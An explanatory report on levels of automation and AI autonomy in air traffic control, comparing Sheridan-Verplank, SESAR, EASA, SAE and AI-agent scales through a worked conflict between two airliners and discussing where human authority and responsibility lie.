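# Levels of automation for AI systems, and the difference between information support and autonomous action in air traffic

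## Background: what can be automated, and who does what in air traffic

A level of automation is a grade for how much of a task a machine does and how much it leaves to a person. The grades range from a machine that might only collect and display data to one that chooses a course of action and carries it out with nobody involved. Engineers use them to divide work between people and machines, and regulators use them to decide how much evidence to require before a system goes into service. Much of the practical interest is in the boundary between systems that help a person decide and systems that choose and act on their own. A manufacturer whose product only helps a person decide can claim that a person remains in charge, but whether that is true depends on details that a single grade leaves out.

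Air traffic is a convenient field for working through those details because its rules are public and exact, and machines already do much of the work. ATCEUC, a European grouping of controllers' unions, wrote its *White paper on automation* (2015) with Airbus and associations of pilots and controllers. Its list of advances already made in ground systems includes fully automated exchange of flight plan data, conflict detection, and the download of data from aircraft.

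### Who does what in air traffic

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft separated, mainly by issuing clearances. A clearance authorises an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions, for example to descend to a given level. The pilot flies the aircraft and either carries out the clearance or declines it. A traffic manager balances traffic demand and capacity across an airspace, perhaps by holding departures on the ground when too many flights are heading for the same area, but does not separate individual aircraft.

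The separation minimum is the smallest distance that the rules allow between two aircraft. According to Airservices Australia's *Separation standards*, controllers must keep aircraft apart either vertically or horizontally. The Australian horizontal standard for aircraft at the same altitude is 5 nautical miles (9.26 km) en route between airports and 3 nautical miles in the terminal airspace around them. SKYbrary's *Separation Standards* gives the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) vertical minimum as 1,000 feet below flight level 290 (roughly 29,000 feet) and 2,000 feet above it, except in airspace with reduced minima. A flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet on a common pressure setting.

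Countries base their standards on ICAO's provisions and publish any differences, so 5 miles is a common en-route separation but not a universal one. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the separation that controllers must maintain. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 miles below flight level 600 in its main en-route system, and 10 miles at or above that level. It permits 3 miles up to flight level 230 if several conditions are met, including reliable position data.

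Controllers issue clearances by voice or by data link, a two-way text channel between ground and cockpit. SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* describes data link as an alternative to voice for non-urgent messages, which appear on a flight deck display. The crew must answer a clearance sent this way, and valid replies in the FAA's *Section 2. En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* include WILCO (will comply), UNABLE and STANDBY. The same rules bar controllers from sending some instructions by data link, such as clearing an aircraft out of a holding pattern. When a controller is unsure whether a clearance arrived, the FAA's *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications* requires the controller to keep protecting the airspace the clearance covers until the crew responds. Sending a clearance therefore doesn't change an aircraft's path until a pilot acts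 on it.

### One conflict, four functions

Suppose two airliners are cruising at flight level 270 on tracks that cross at a right angle. Both have a ground speed of 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. The first is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and the second is 44. Someone or something has to keep them from passing too close, and that work divides into parts that a machine can take over one at a time.

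*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws on it in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), which lists four classes of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision-making and action implementation.

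*Information acquisition* is the sensing, collecting and registering of data. For the two airliners, this data includes their radar positions, the altitudes their equipment reports and their flight plans. At the end of this step, the two appear as symbols on the controller's screen, among perhaps a dozen others. Both are labelled with the same level, but nothing yet marks them as a pair that needs attention.

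*Information analysis* means combining the data, inferring from it or predicting what comes next. When two aircraft fly at equal speeds on paths that cross at a right angle, the closest distance between them is the difference in their distances to the crossing point, divided by the square root of two. Here that is 4/√2, or about 2.8 nautical miles, well under the minimum of 5. They reach their closest point after five and a quarter minutes, and come within 5 miles of each other about 20 seconds before that. This forecast depends on the speeds. If the second aircraft were flying at 440 knots, the two would pass 5.4 miles apart and would stay far enough apart without any intervention.

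*Decision-making* is the selection of one course of action from several. The controller could send one aircraft down to flight level 260, since 1,000 feet of vertical separation is enough at this height, or turn the second aircraft to pass behind the first. Slowing the second aircraft by 40 knots at once would also work, as the figures above show, but the margin would be small and an airliner takes time to lose speed. Each option uses extra fuel or time, and the best one depends on the surrounding traffic. For example, there may be a third aircraft at flight level 260. Suppose the controller chooses the descent for the second aircraft.

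*Action implementation* is carrying out the chosen act. The controller issues the clearance, the crew answers WILCO and the pilot flies the descent. Because the controller's act is issuing the clearance, software at the controller's desk that transmits clearances automates action implementation in the controller's task, even though it does not control the aircraft.

Any of the four functions can be automated while a person does the rest. A surveillance system that merges radar returns into one picture performs only acquisition. A conflict detector performs analysis. It flags the pair of aircraft and their forecast separation of 2.8 miles, and the controller decides how to resolve the conflict. Another tool might rank the descent, the turn and the speed change by cost, which is decision support, or choose one itself, which automates the decision. Software can also automate only the final step,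 composing and sending the message after a controller has worked out everything unaided and picked "descend to flight level 260" from a menu.

Designers do not have to automate the functions in order. A clerk could type positions into a program that then picks a remedy and transmits it. Nobody would want this arrangement, but it is possible, so you cannot be certain how far the other functions are automated from knowing how far one is.

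Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes the human's work as well as replacing part of it. A controller with a conflict detector, for example, spends less effort searching the screen for pairs of aircraft that may conflict and more on judging the alerts, which is a different skill.

### Automation, AI and autonomy

EASA defines automation, AI and autonomy separately, though people often treat AI as a stronger kind of automation and autonomy as the strongest. Automation is the use of control systems and information technologies in a way that reduces the need for human input, typically in repetitive tasks. AI is technology that, for objectives humans define, can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence the environments it interacts with. EASA took the AI definition from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The definition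 is very broad, covering systems built on logic or statistics as well as machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data.

Neither definition specifies what is left for the person to do. For example, a program could follow a fixed rule that whenever two aircraft at the same level are due to pass within 5 miles of each other, the one further from the crossing point is told to descend 1,000 feet. A programmer could write this in a few lines of ordinary code, without any learning. If connected to the data link, the program would issue clearances without any action by the controller.

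How a system computes its output does not determine whether it informs or acts. One of the air traffic use cases in EASA's concept paper is AI-based prediction of climb and descent rates. A neural network (a model whose many parameters are set by training on examples) that does this job may be hard to inspect, but it only gives the controller a better forecast. The method of computing still matters for safety, and EASA regards machine learning models as harder to verify than rule-based software.

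Autonomy is the hardest of the three to define. EASA, adapting an international standard, reserves the word for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. The night-shift rule is not autonomous under this definition, because it can change neither its goal nor the airspace it works in. EASA would class it as "advanced automation", the use of a system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. EASA does not always follow its own definition, and the same paper describes industry as seeking "more autonomy of the machine" when it means advanced automation. The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends to advanced automation, for comment until 12 August 2026.

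For judging a single clearance, the strict sense of autonomy is too demanding. Software could choose a descent and send it to the crew without asking anyone, and the word would not apply. It is more useful to describe the act than the system. An *automatic action* is an act that the system carries out, whoever chose it. An *autonomous action* is an act that the system both chooses and carries out without a person's approval of that act. Every autonomous action is thus automatic, but plenty of automatic actions are not autonomous, as the descent to flight level 260 shows:

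| Who picks the descent | Who approves it | Who sends the clearance | Kind of action by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Controller | Controller, by voice | None |
| System suggests it | Controller | Controller, by voice | None |
| Controller | Controller | System, by data link | Automatic |
| System suggests it | Controller | System, by data link | Automatic |
| System | Nobody | System, by data link | Automatic and autonomous |

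In the definition, "of that act" means that the approval has to be for the specific act. A controller who switches a tool on at the start of a shift has approved its use, but has not approved the descent instruction it sends to a particular aircraft three hours later.

### Authority and responsibility

EASA defines authority as the ability to decide without first getting approval from another participant in the operation. Authority applies to particular decisions, and several people can hold some of it at once. For example, a controller can choose a descent over a turn without anyone's permission, but the crew can still answer UNABLE, and the controller then has to find an alternative.

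Responsibility means answering for an act and its consequences. EASA's definition of accountability, a related term, also requires a person to be able to explain their aims, motivations and reasons.

Control over a situation and responsibility for it often belong to different people, even where no AI is involved. A traffic manager may accept a heavy flow of flights into an area, and the controller who had no say in that decision must then keep them separated. Similarly, the data link rule on lost messages requires the controller to protect the airspace until the crew replies, even though the controller cannot make them reply.

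Automation can widen the gap between authority and responsibility. EASA foresees systems to which the end user, the person who works with the system in operation, releases part of the authority while remaining accountable for the operation throughout. A designer can transfer authority fairly easily, for example by removing the "accept" button from a conflict tool so that it transmits its chosen remedy at once. Responsibility stays with a person or organisation, because software has no motives to explain and bears no consequences. That person or organisation may have had very little to do with the act.

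Suppose the tool sends the second airliner down to flight level 260 without accounting for a third aircraft there. Under EASA's scheme, the controller remains accountable if they were overseeing the tool. That seems reasonable if the controller could see the clearance coming and had time to stop it, but much less reasonable if the clearance appeared for two seconds during a busy exchange with another crew. In a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. Its 2024 concept paper had left the question of responsibility to future guidance.

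When a tool only informs or suggests, the controller keeps both the authority and the responsibility, so formally none of these issues arises. But authority is an ability that can go unused, and a controller who accepts every suggestion without reading it has as much authority as one who checks them all.

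## Choosing a scale: what the level numbers mean

Suppose a tool suggests that the second airliner descend to flight level 260, the controller presses "accept" and the tool sends the clearance. This arrangement is level 5 of 10 on the best-known early scale, Level 2 in Europe's current plan for air traffic management, and possibly Level 1 on a recent scale for AI agents. The numbers differ because some scales measure the machine's share of a single decision, while others start from what the person still has to do.

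### Ten levels for one decision

The ten-level scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. Engineers at the time wanted to hand parts of this work to a computer. One system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let an operator program an arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, then run the whole sequence with one button. The scale sets out the ways in which a human and a computer can divide such a job:

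| Level | Division of the job |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
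| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to tell the human |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all |

At level 5 the computer acts automatically, but only after a person has approved the action. From level 6 upwards it acts autonomously, because it goes ahead unless someone stops it, and not stopping an action is different from approving it. The computer acts in exactly the same way at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in what the human learns about the action afterwards. The scale therefore mixes at least two quantities, the computer's share of the job and the human's knowledge of what the computer did.

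A revised list that Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000 differs from the 1978 list at the lowest levels. At level 1, the computer offers no help and the human makes all the decisions and takes all the actions. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. A controller who picks "descend to flight level 260" from a menu and lets software transmit it is at level 1 on the 1978 list but fits no level on the revised one.

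Neither list has a good place for a conflict detector. The detector helps the controller a great deal, but only before anyone considers options, and the lists are mainly about options.

### A separate grade for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by rating each of the four functions separately, from low to high. A conflict detector then gets a high rating for information acquisition and analysis and a low one for the other two functions, while the menu tool gets a high rating only for action implementation. The designer is supposed to choose each rating by asking first how that level of automation would affect the person's performance, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

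They did not, however, work out detailed grades for every function. A project within SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, set out to do this. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) explains that the ten-level scale essentially covered the selection of decisions and actions, and that the other functions needed their own grades. The project combined theoretical work with an analysis of 26 automated functions, some on the ground and some in aircraft. It produced a table with a column for each of the four functions, each starting at a manual grade 0. Above that, there are five grades for information acquisition, five for information analysis, six for decision and action selection and eight for action implementation.

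The letters A to D identify the columns, and the same number can mean different levels of automation in different columns. C6 is full automation of the decision, but D6 is only medium-level automation of the action, so averaging the grades into a single score would make no sense. Grade 1 in every column is "artefact-supported", meaning the person works with a non-digital aid such as a paper flight strip.

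Unlike the older lists, the decision column also distinguishes between systems that propose options but leave the person free to think of another (C2) and "rigid" decision support (C3). Under the full definitions, which Save and Feuerberg published in 2012, a person at C3 can only pick from the system's options or ask for new ones. A controller whose C3 tool offers a descent, a turn or a speed change could not use it to climb the aircraft. From C4 upwards, the system makes the decision.

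Save's example of a C4 system is TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment aboard airliners. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS gives the crew a resolution advisory for one specific manoeuvre. The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by following the visual indications. Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies it. The decision grade is C4 in both cases because TCAS selects the manoeuvre, but the action grade rises from D2 to D6 when the autopilot flies it.

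Some people outside the cockpit concluded that the new mode took the pilot out of the loop. Save disagrees, because the crew must still monitor the manoeuvre, can disconnect the autopilot and fly manually, and has to deal with air traffic control. This argument is fair but incomplete, because monitoring a manoeuvre is a different job from flying one.

A higher grade isn't always better. Some tools that look for conflicts several minutes ahead check only when the controller asks, for instance before issuing a clearance. Others raise alerts by themselves, which is a higher grade of analysis. According to test reports, the higher grade was better in simpler airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, trajectory predictions were less accurate and the automatic tools produced too many nuisance alerts, so the lower grade was the better compromise.

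The second example is an arrival manager, a tool that helps controllers sequence aircraft for landing. One configuration gave loose advice, such as a "G" beside an aircraft that needed to gain two minutes or more. The other specified the exact ground speed and the time to start descending. In principle, the precise version would have produced a steadier sequence if controllers had followed it strictly. But terrain and airspace constraints at the test site often made this impractical, and a controller who could not follow the precise advice exactly had to ignore it. Controllers preferred the loose version because they could gain or lose the time in their own way.

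The study also found that controllers' tools mostly automated information acquisition and analysis, while aircraft systems mostly automated action implementation. Save attributes this difference to the work itself. Pilots spend more time carrying out actions, and controllers spend more time monitoring, planning and communicating.

### The levels in Europe's plan

Four grades per system are awkward in a planning document. The European ATM Master Plan, which sets priorities for modernising air traffic management (ATM) across Europe, uses a single number. The 2020 edition had six levels. At Level 0, automation helps the human acquire, exchange and analyse information. Level 1, "decision support", adds action selection for some tasks, so it covers three of the four functions. Level 2 adds action implementation for some tasks, but a human always initiates the action. Automation can initiate some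 actions at Level 3 and most actions at Level 4. At Level 5 there is no human operator.

Words like "some" and "most" leave a lot of room for argument, because two people with different lists of tasks could grade the same system differently. SESAR JU's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) has a new set of definitions that depend less on counting tasks and more on who selects an action and who implements it. SESAR JU is the partnership that runs the research programme. Its new edition has no Level 5, and it names a human role for each level above 0:

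| Level | What the automation does | Human role | Human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: low automation | Gathers, exchanges and analyses data | Takes all decisions (no named role) | Full |
| 1: decision support | Offers several options or a "solution space" | Enhanced decision-maker | Full |
| 2: resolution support | Proposes the best solution, then implements what the human has settled on | Director | Full |
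| 3: conditional automation | Selects and implements the solution | Supervisor | Partial |
| 4: confined automation | Takes and implements all decisions within a predefined scope | Safeguarder | Limited |

A solution space is the set of feasible solutions. For the two airliners, a Level 1 tool might shade every heading and flight level that would keep them apart and leave the controller to choose one. A Level 2 tool would propose the descent to flight level 260, and the controller could accept it or choose another solution.

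At Levels 0 and 1 the human implements the decision "with or without execution support", so software can help transmit a clearance that a person has decided on. Autonomous action begins at Level 3. The human supervisor decides which aircraft the automation will guide but does not approve each clearance. The supervisor can override the automation, perhaps because of something it has no data on. At Level 4 the system works silently until it is about to leave its predefined scope, when it prompts the human to supervise. Any human intervention returns it to Level 3.

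The plan also maps its levels to EASA's for automation that uses AI, but the numbers don't always match. EASA's Level 1A corresponds to the plan's Level 0, and EASA's Level 1B corresponds to the plan's Level 1. A supplier could therefore correctly describe the same trajectory predictor as Level 1 on EASA's scale and Level 0 on the plan's.

SESAR JU plans for European ATM to operate at Level 0 by 2030, with machine learning gradually coming into use, and at Level 2 by 2035. By 2045 it should reach Level 4 for certain phases of flight, falling back to lower levels outside the predefined scope. SESAR JU sets no date for the whole system to operate at Level 1.

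These dates are targets, and according to the same document, new systems are not arriving fast enough to keep up with traffic. The dates apply to European ATM as a whole, not to any particular tool. Controllers already get limited help from tools that detect and resolve conflicts, and arrival managers already give advice. So the 2030 target does not mean that every tool in service that year will be limited to analysis.

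### Cars

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes J3016, a six-level scale for driving automation. It grades how much of the driving a feature performs on a sustained basis. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed while the driver does the rest. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is an example. A Level 2 feature both steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.

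At Level 3 the feature does all of the driving under specified conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 feature can bring the car to a safe stop without that person's help, and a Level 5 feature can drive wherever a human driver could.

None of these levels is for advice. Blind-spot warnings are at Level 0, and so is automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only for a moment. But the car brakes without anyone's approval, so this is an autonomous action at the lowest level of the scale. Someone who comes to air traffic from the car industry might therefore wrongly expect a Level 1 air traffic tool to control something continuously, or wrongly assume that a Level 0 tool never acts by itself.

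### AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions in some environment, such as clicking buttons in a web browser. Several groups have proposed autonomy levels for agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step.

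In this example, the agent stays the same and the user's role varies. The agent can operate a computer through its screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. In every case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At Level 1 the user is an *operator* who plans the research, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion. At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator* who edits a shared plan, divides the tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's work at any time.

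At Level 3 the agent leads and the user is a *consultant* who can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take direct control. At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it can't continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action. At Level 5 the user is an *observer* who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

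This scale measures who leads a whole piece of work, so the "accept" button in the conflict tool does not determine the tool's level. If the controller manages the traffic and consults the tool about one conflict, the tool looks like Level 1. It looks like Level 4 if it manages the traffic and needs the controller only to approve the descent. A person approves the clearance in both cases, but the Level 4 controller has probably thought much less about the surrounding traffic. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at that level.

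The proposed test for an agent's level is less convincing than the definitions. An evaluator runs the agent with no user involvement, then adds more help in each round until the agent passes. The level depends on how much help it needed. An agent too weak to finish alone could therefore get the same level as a strong one whose developer built it to ask for approval. The level would then partly reflect capability, which the definition was meant to leave out.

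Other recent work uses the five levels with small changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to help sort companies' own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. Its Level 1, in which the user directs all of the agent's actions, is slightly narrower than the original, in which the agent can volunteer suggestions.

The terms and starting numbers also vary between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the five levels along with an earlier list by Morris and colleagues (2023), which names the role of the AI instead of the role of the user. A "consultant" is a Level 2 AI that contributes only when a human invokes it on the earlier list, but a Level 3 human whom the agent asks for advice on the newer one. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) also has five levels, but numbers them from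 0 to 4 and matches them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### Do levels mislead designers?

Some specialists see a deeper problem than inconsistent numbering. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticised the practice of dividing work by listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). This practice assumes that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods argued that automation instead creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unanticipated ones. In their view, designers should focus less on how much to automate and more on how people and automation will work together.

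The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar conclusion in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It found that levels of autonomy did not help designers much and drew attention to the computer when the important thing was its collaboration with the operator. It also noted that a system can be at more than one level at once because it performs several functions simultaneously. The board recommended that the department stop trying to define levels.

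Any scale with one number has a serious problem, because designers can automate each function to a different extent. Grading each function separately, as the SESAR taxonomy does, largely solves this. It does not answer Dekker and Woods's objection, because even four accurate grades give little information about how the controller's work will change.

The argument resumed after the engineer David Kaber questioned in a journal article how useful levels are for design. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes several of the published responses. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning thought the whole framework was "approaching a crisis". John Lee suggested that several perspectives might serve designers better than refining the single question of who does what. Sheridan, who helped create the original scale, doubted that dividing functions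 between people and automation could ever become a science, and expected designers to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error. He had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than expected.

Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the 2000 model, offered a defence in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that adjustments to a trade-off model can meet some, but not all, of Kaber's concerns. In that model, more automation tends to improve routine performance but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. If that holds, a designer can also infer something about the person from a system's level of automation.

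In Save's two examples, the taxonomy let the researchers describe exactly how one conflict detector or arrival manager differed from another, which would have been hard with the word "automated" alone. To find out which version would work better, they still needed trials with controllers in a particular airspace. Regulators need a scale for a simpler purpose, to sort systems into categories before deciding what evidence to ask for. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites SAE J3016 as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

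So levels seem more useful for describing a system than for designing one, provided the description names the scale. The table shows what Level 1 means on each scale and whether the machine can act at that level.

| Scale | Meaning of Level 1 | Can the machine carry out an act? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | The human does everything up to implementation | Yes, once the human hands the job over |
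| Revised list in Parasuraman and colleagues, 2000 | The computer offers no help | No |
| SESAR taxonomy, as in Save | The person uses a non-digital aid, in whichever function is being graded | No |
| European ATM Master Plan, 2020 edition | Support for acquisition, analysis and, for some tasks, action selection | No, this begins at Level 2 |
| European ATM Master Plan, 2025 edition (SESAR JU) | The automation offers options and the human chooses | It can help the human to implement the choice |
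| EASA AI levels | Support for acquisition and analysis (1A) or for decision-making (1B) | No, this begins at Level 2 |
| SAE J3016 | The feature steers or controls speed | Yes, continuously |
| AI agents, Feng and colleagues | The user plans and leads while the agent helps on demand | Yes, when the user invokes it or approves |

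## Classifying a system step by step

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks the applicant, the organisation seeking approval for a system, to establish who will use the system, for what and under which conditions before assigning it a level. The order matters because the same software can belong to different levels depending on how people work with it. A conflict resolution tool is a realistic example, since Waller lists conflict detection and resolution among the concrete uses of AI in aviation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

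### From end users to functions

The applicant starts by listing the end users, with each one's role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training. The list also states whether each person will team up with the system through "cooperation" (EASA's term for Level 2A), through "collaboration" (Level 2B), or not at all. For a conflict tool, the obvious end user is the controller, but a traffic manager who receives the tool's forecasts belongs on the list too.

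Listing the wrong person as an end user could change the classification. Suppose a tool sends clearances to aircraft without asking the controller, and its supplier lists the pilots as end users. The supplier could then claim a Level 1 grade by arguing that the tool only makes suggestions, since a crew can always answer UNABLE. The next step makes this argument hard to defend, because the applicant has to name each end user's goals and the "high-level tasks" they will perform with the system. Keeping aircraft separated is the controller's task, and a crew doesn't have the controller's picture of the surrounding traffic.

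EASA defines a task as a discrete and complete activity. It defines a high-level task as a cluster of tasks at the highest level where the person and the system interact. In its cockpit example, the goal is to manage the flight profile and the high-level task is to descend the aircraft. The system controls the speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), which applies a regulated assessment framework to AI agents, lists the tasks of a controller. The list includes issuing clearances that resolve conflicts, monitoring how the separation actions are carried out, and adjusting them when necessary. These tasks belong together, so "resolve conflicts between aircraft" is a reasonable high-level task for the tool.

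The applicant then decides where the system begins and ends. European air traffic rules define a functional system as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. An AI-based system, as EASA uses the term, contains ordinary subsystems alongside at least one that uses machine learning. The conflict tool therefore includes a display, and perhaps a connection to the data link, as well as a neural network.

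One of the next steps is to write the concept of operations, which describes who does what with the system, where and under which limits. It includes scenarios written from the end user's point of view, each beginning with a triggering event. For the two airliners at flight level 270, the trigger would be the forecast that they will pass 2.8 miles apart, and the scenario would end with one of them established at flight level 260. EASA also expects scenarios in which the system performs badly. An applicant might describe what happens if the altitude data for a third aircraft, already at flight level 260, drops out.

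The limits make up the operational domain, the conditions under which the system should work as intended. Some limits depend on others. For example, a designer might restrict the tool to 20 aircraft at a time in calm weather but only 10 when thunderstorms push crews off their planned routes. With machine learning, the operational domain also guides which data the developer collects. If the training and test data include no thunderstorms, the developer has little evidence of how the tool will behave near one.

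The applicant also carries out a functional analysis, breaking the system's functions into smaller ones and assigning each to a component. This separates the machine learning parts from the rest. In the conflict tool, one model might predict trajectories and another might rank the possible remedies, while ordinary code calculates distances, draws the display and formats messages. EASA wants the applicant to involve end-user representatives from planning to approval. A working controller could probably spot an unrealistic scenario much sooner than a developer.

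### The levels and the end user's authority

After this preparation, the applicant classifies the system and justifies the choice. EASA's scheme has six grades:

| AI level | What the system contributes to the high-level task | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Support to information acquisition and information analysis | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Support to decision-making | Full |
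| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic action implementation | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action implementation | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action implementation | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action implementation | Not applicable |

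The words "directed", "supervised", "safeguarded" and "non-supervised" have exact meanings here. An end user who *directs* the system can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. One who *supervises* it can also intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions with relative independence, and user and system share an understanding of the situation. One who *safeguards* it can override it after an alert, when safety or security requires it. In *non-supervised* operation, there is no end user to override the system.

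Level 1A covers any improvement to the information in front of the user, from sorting it to predicting what comes next. A system reaches Level 1B when it helps the user choose between courses of action, even if there are only two. In EASA's example, a pilot either accepts a suggested radio frequency or amends it. The system doesn't have to show every possible option.

At Level 2A, the system can decide and act while the user watches. For instance, at the last permitted height, it might decide to continue a landing, but the pilot could still abandon the approach. The division of tasks follows a pattern fixed in advance. At Level 2B, the system and the user can redivide the work in real time, as with a virtual co-pilot that discusses the plan with the human pilot in ordinary language.

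At Level 3A, the end user can override the system only when safety requires it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. At Level 3B, no end user is involved in the operation. EASA left the exact boundary between 3A and 3B for later guidance.

At Level 2A, the pilot has "full" authority only because they can monitor and overrule everything. The landing system continues the approach without asking for their approval, so this is autonomous action in the sense that applies to clearances. EASA's table also lists "full" authority for a controller whose tool can't send anything. A supplier's statement that the user "retains full authority" therefore doesn't establish that a person approves each act.

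### Rules for choosing a level

Under the 2024 paper, only systems with at least one machine learning model get a level. A fixed rule in ordinary code would have no AI level, even if it sent clearances without the controller's approval. The proposed third issue of EASA's guidance extends it to symbolic AI, which draws inferences from an explicit store of knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the issue's opening chapters, explains that EASA still separates these systems from traditional programs whose rules a person has written out in full. The lack of an AI level therefore doesn't show that a system leaves decisions to people.

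EASA also warns applicants not to divide the system too finely. Suppose the conflict tool contains a small model that matches each new radar return to an aircraft and updates the aircraft's track without oversight. Within the task of resolving conflicts, this model only helps to acquire information, and the controller was never supposed to approve each match. Someone who classified the function alone might mistakenly call it Level 3B because it appears to make non-supervised decisions and perform non-supervised actions.

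But a task description can also be too vague. If an applicant described the high-level task as "maintain awareness of traffic", a function that ranks remedies might look like a minor addition to the display. A reviewer should read the task descriptions before accepting the level.

When several levels apply, the system is classified at the highest one. If the tool highlights conflicts for controllers (Level 1A) and ranks possible departure delays for the traffic manager (Level 1B), the whole system is Level 1B, even for the controllers who never see the ranking.

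The level also stays fixed during operation. A traffic manager who switches off the ranking at night changes how much of the work is automated but not the AI level, which reflects the system's full capability. EASA contrasts this with automation scales, whose levels can change with the phase of operation or after a failure. The AI level, together with the criticality of the application, determines which of EASA's objectives the developer has to meet, and the developer can't redo the development each time a user changes a setting.

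Finally, an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) shows how easily doubt arises. It presents HaGen, a tool that uses a language model and a collection of aviation safety reports to propose hazard scenarios to safety analysts. The developers class it as Level 1A because an expert reviews, classifies and accepts every output, and the model makes no decisions.

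These are good reasons for ruling out Level 2, but they don't separate 1A from 1B, since a person decides at both. An analyst who accepts or rejects a proposed scenario is much like the pilot who is offered a radio frequency, and EASA puts that pilot's system at 1B. A better argument for 1A is that the tool performs analysis, because a hazard scenario describes what might go wrong, not a course of action. If any doubt remains, EASA's rule leads to 1B.

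### Level 0

The lowest grade in the 2024 paper is 1A. EASA has since added a Level 0, which its paper for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities calls "non-decisional information automation". At this level, AI supports the automated acquisition and analysis of information "without direct end-user interaction and without link to decision-making". The post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls the same level "low automation" and distinguishes it from Level 1 only by whether an end user is in direct contact with the AI.

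Neither Level 0 nor Level 3B has an end user working with the system, so you can't tell from the absence of a user whether a system is at the bottom or the top of the scale. The difference is that a Level 3B system makes decisions and carries them out, while a Level 0 system only prepares information.

The new level also adds to the confusion between scales, because it is much narrower than Level 0 in the European ATM Master Plan, which includes tools that controllers consult directly.

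The addition of Level 0 isn't final. EASA published the proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and was still calling it "proposed" in September, after the comment deadline had passed. An applicant with a background system can reasonably mention Level 0, but should also give the level under the 2024 paper.

### Can a Level 1 system act?

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is harder to place than the table suggests when a system carries out a decision that a person has made. EASA treats this case inconsistently in the 2024 paper.

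In its overview, EASA states that the end user implements all actions at Level 1 and presents this as the key difference from Level 2. It repeats the point when explaining Level 1B, where "support" implies that only the end user implements the chosen action. But the note immediately afterwards allows a Level 1 system to implement actions automatically "depending on the ConOps" (the concept of operations), without affecting its classification. EASA then places automatic implementation of a course of action at Level 2A, "even when the decision is taken by the end user". Its example is an assistant that helps to configure an aircraft automatically for its approach.

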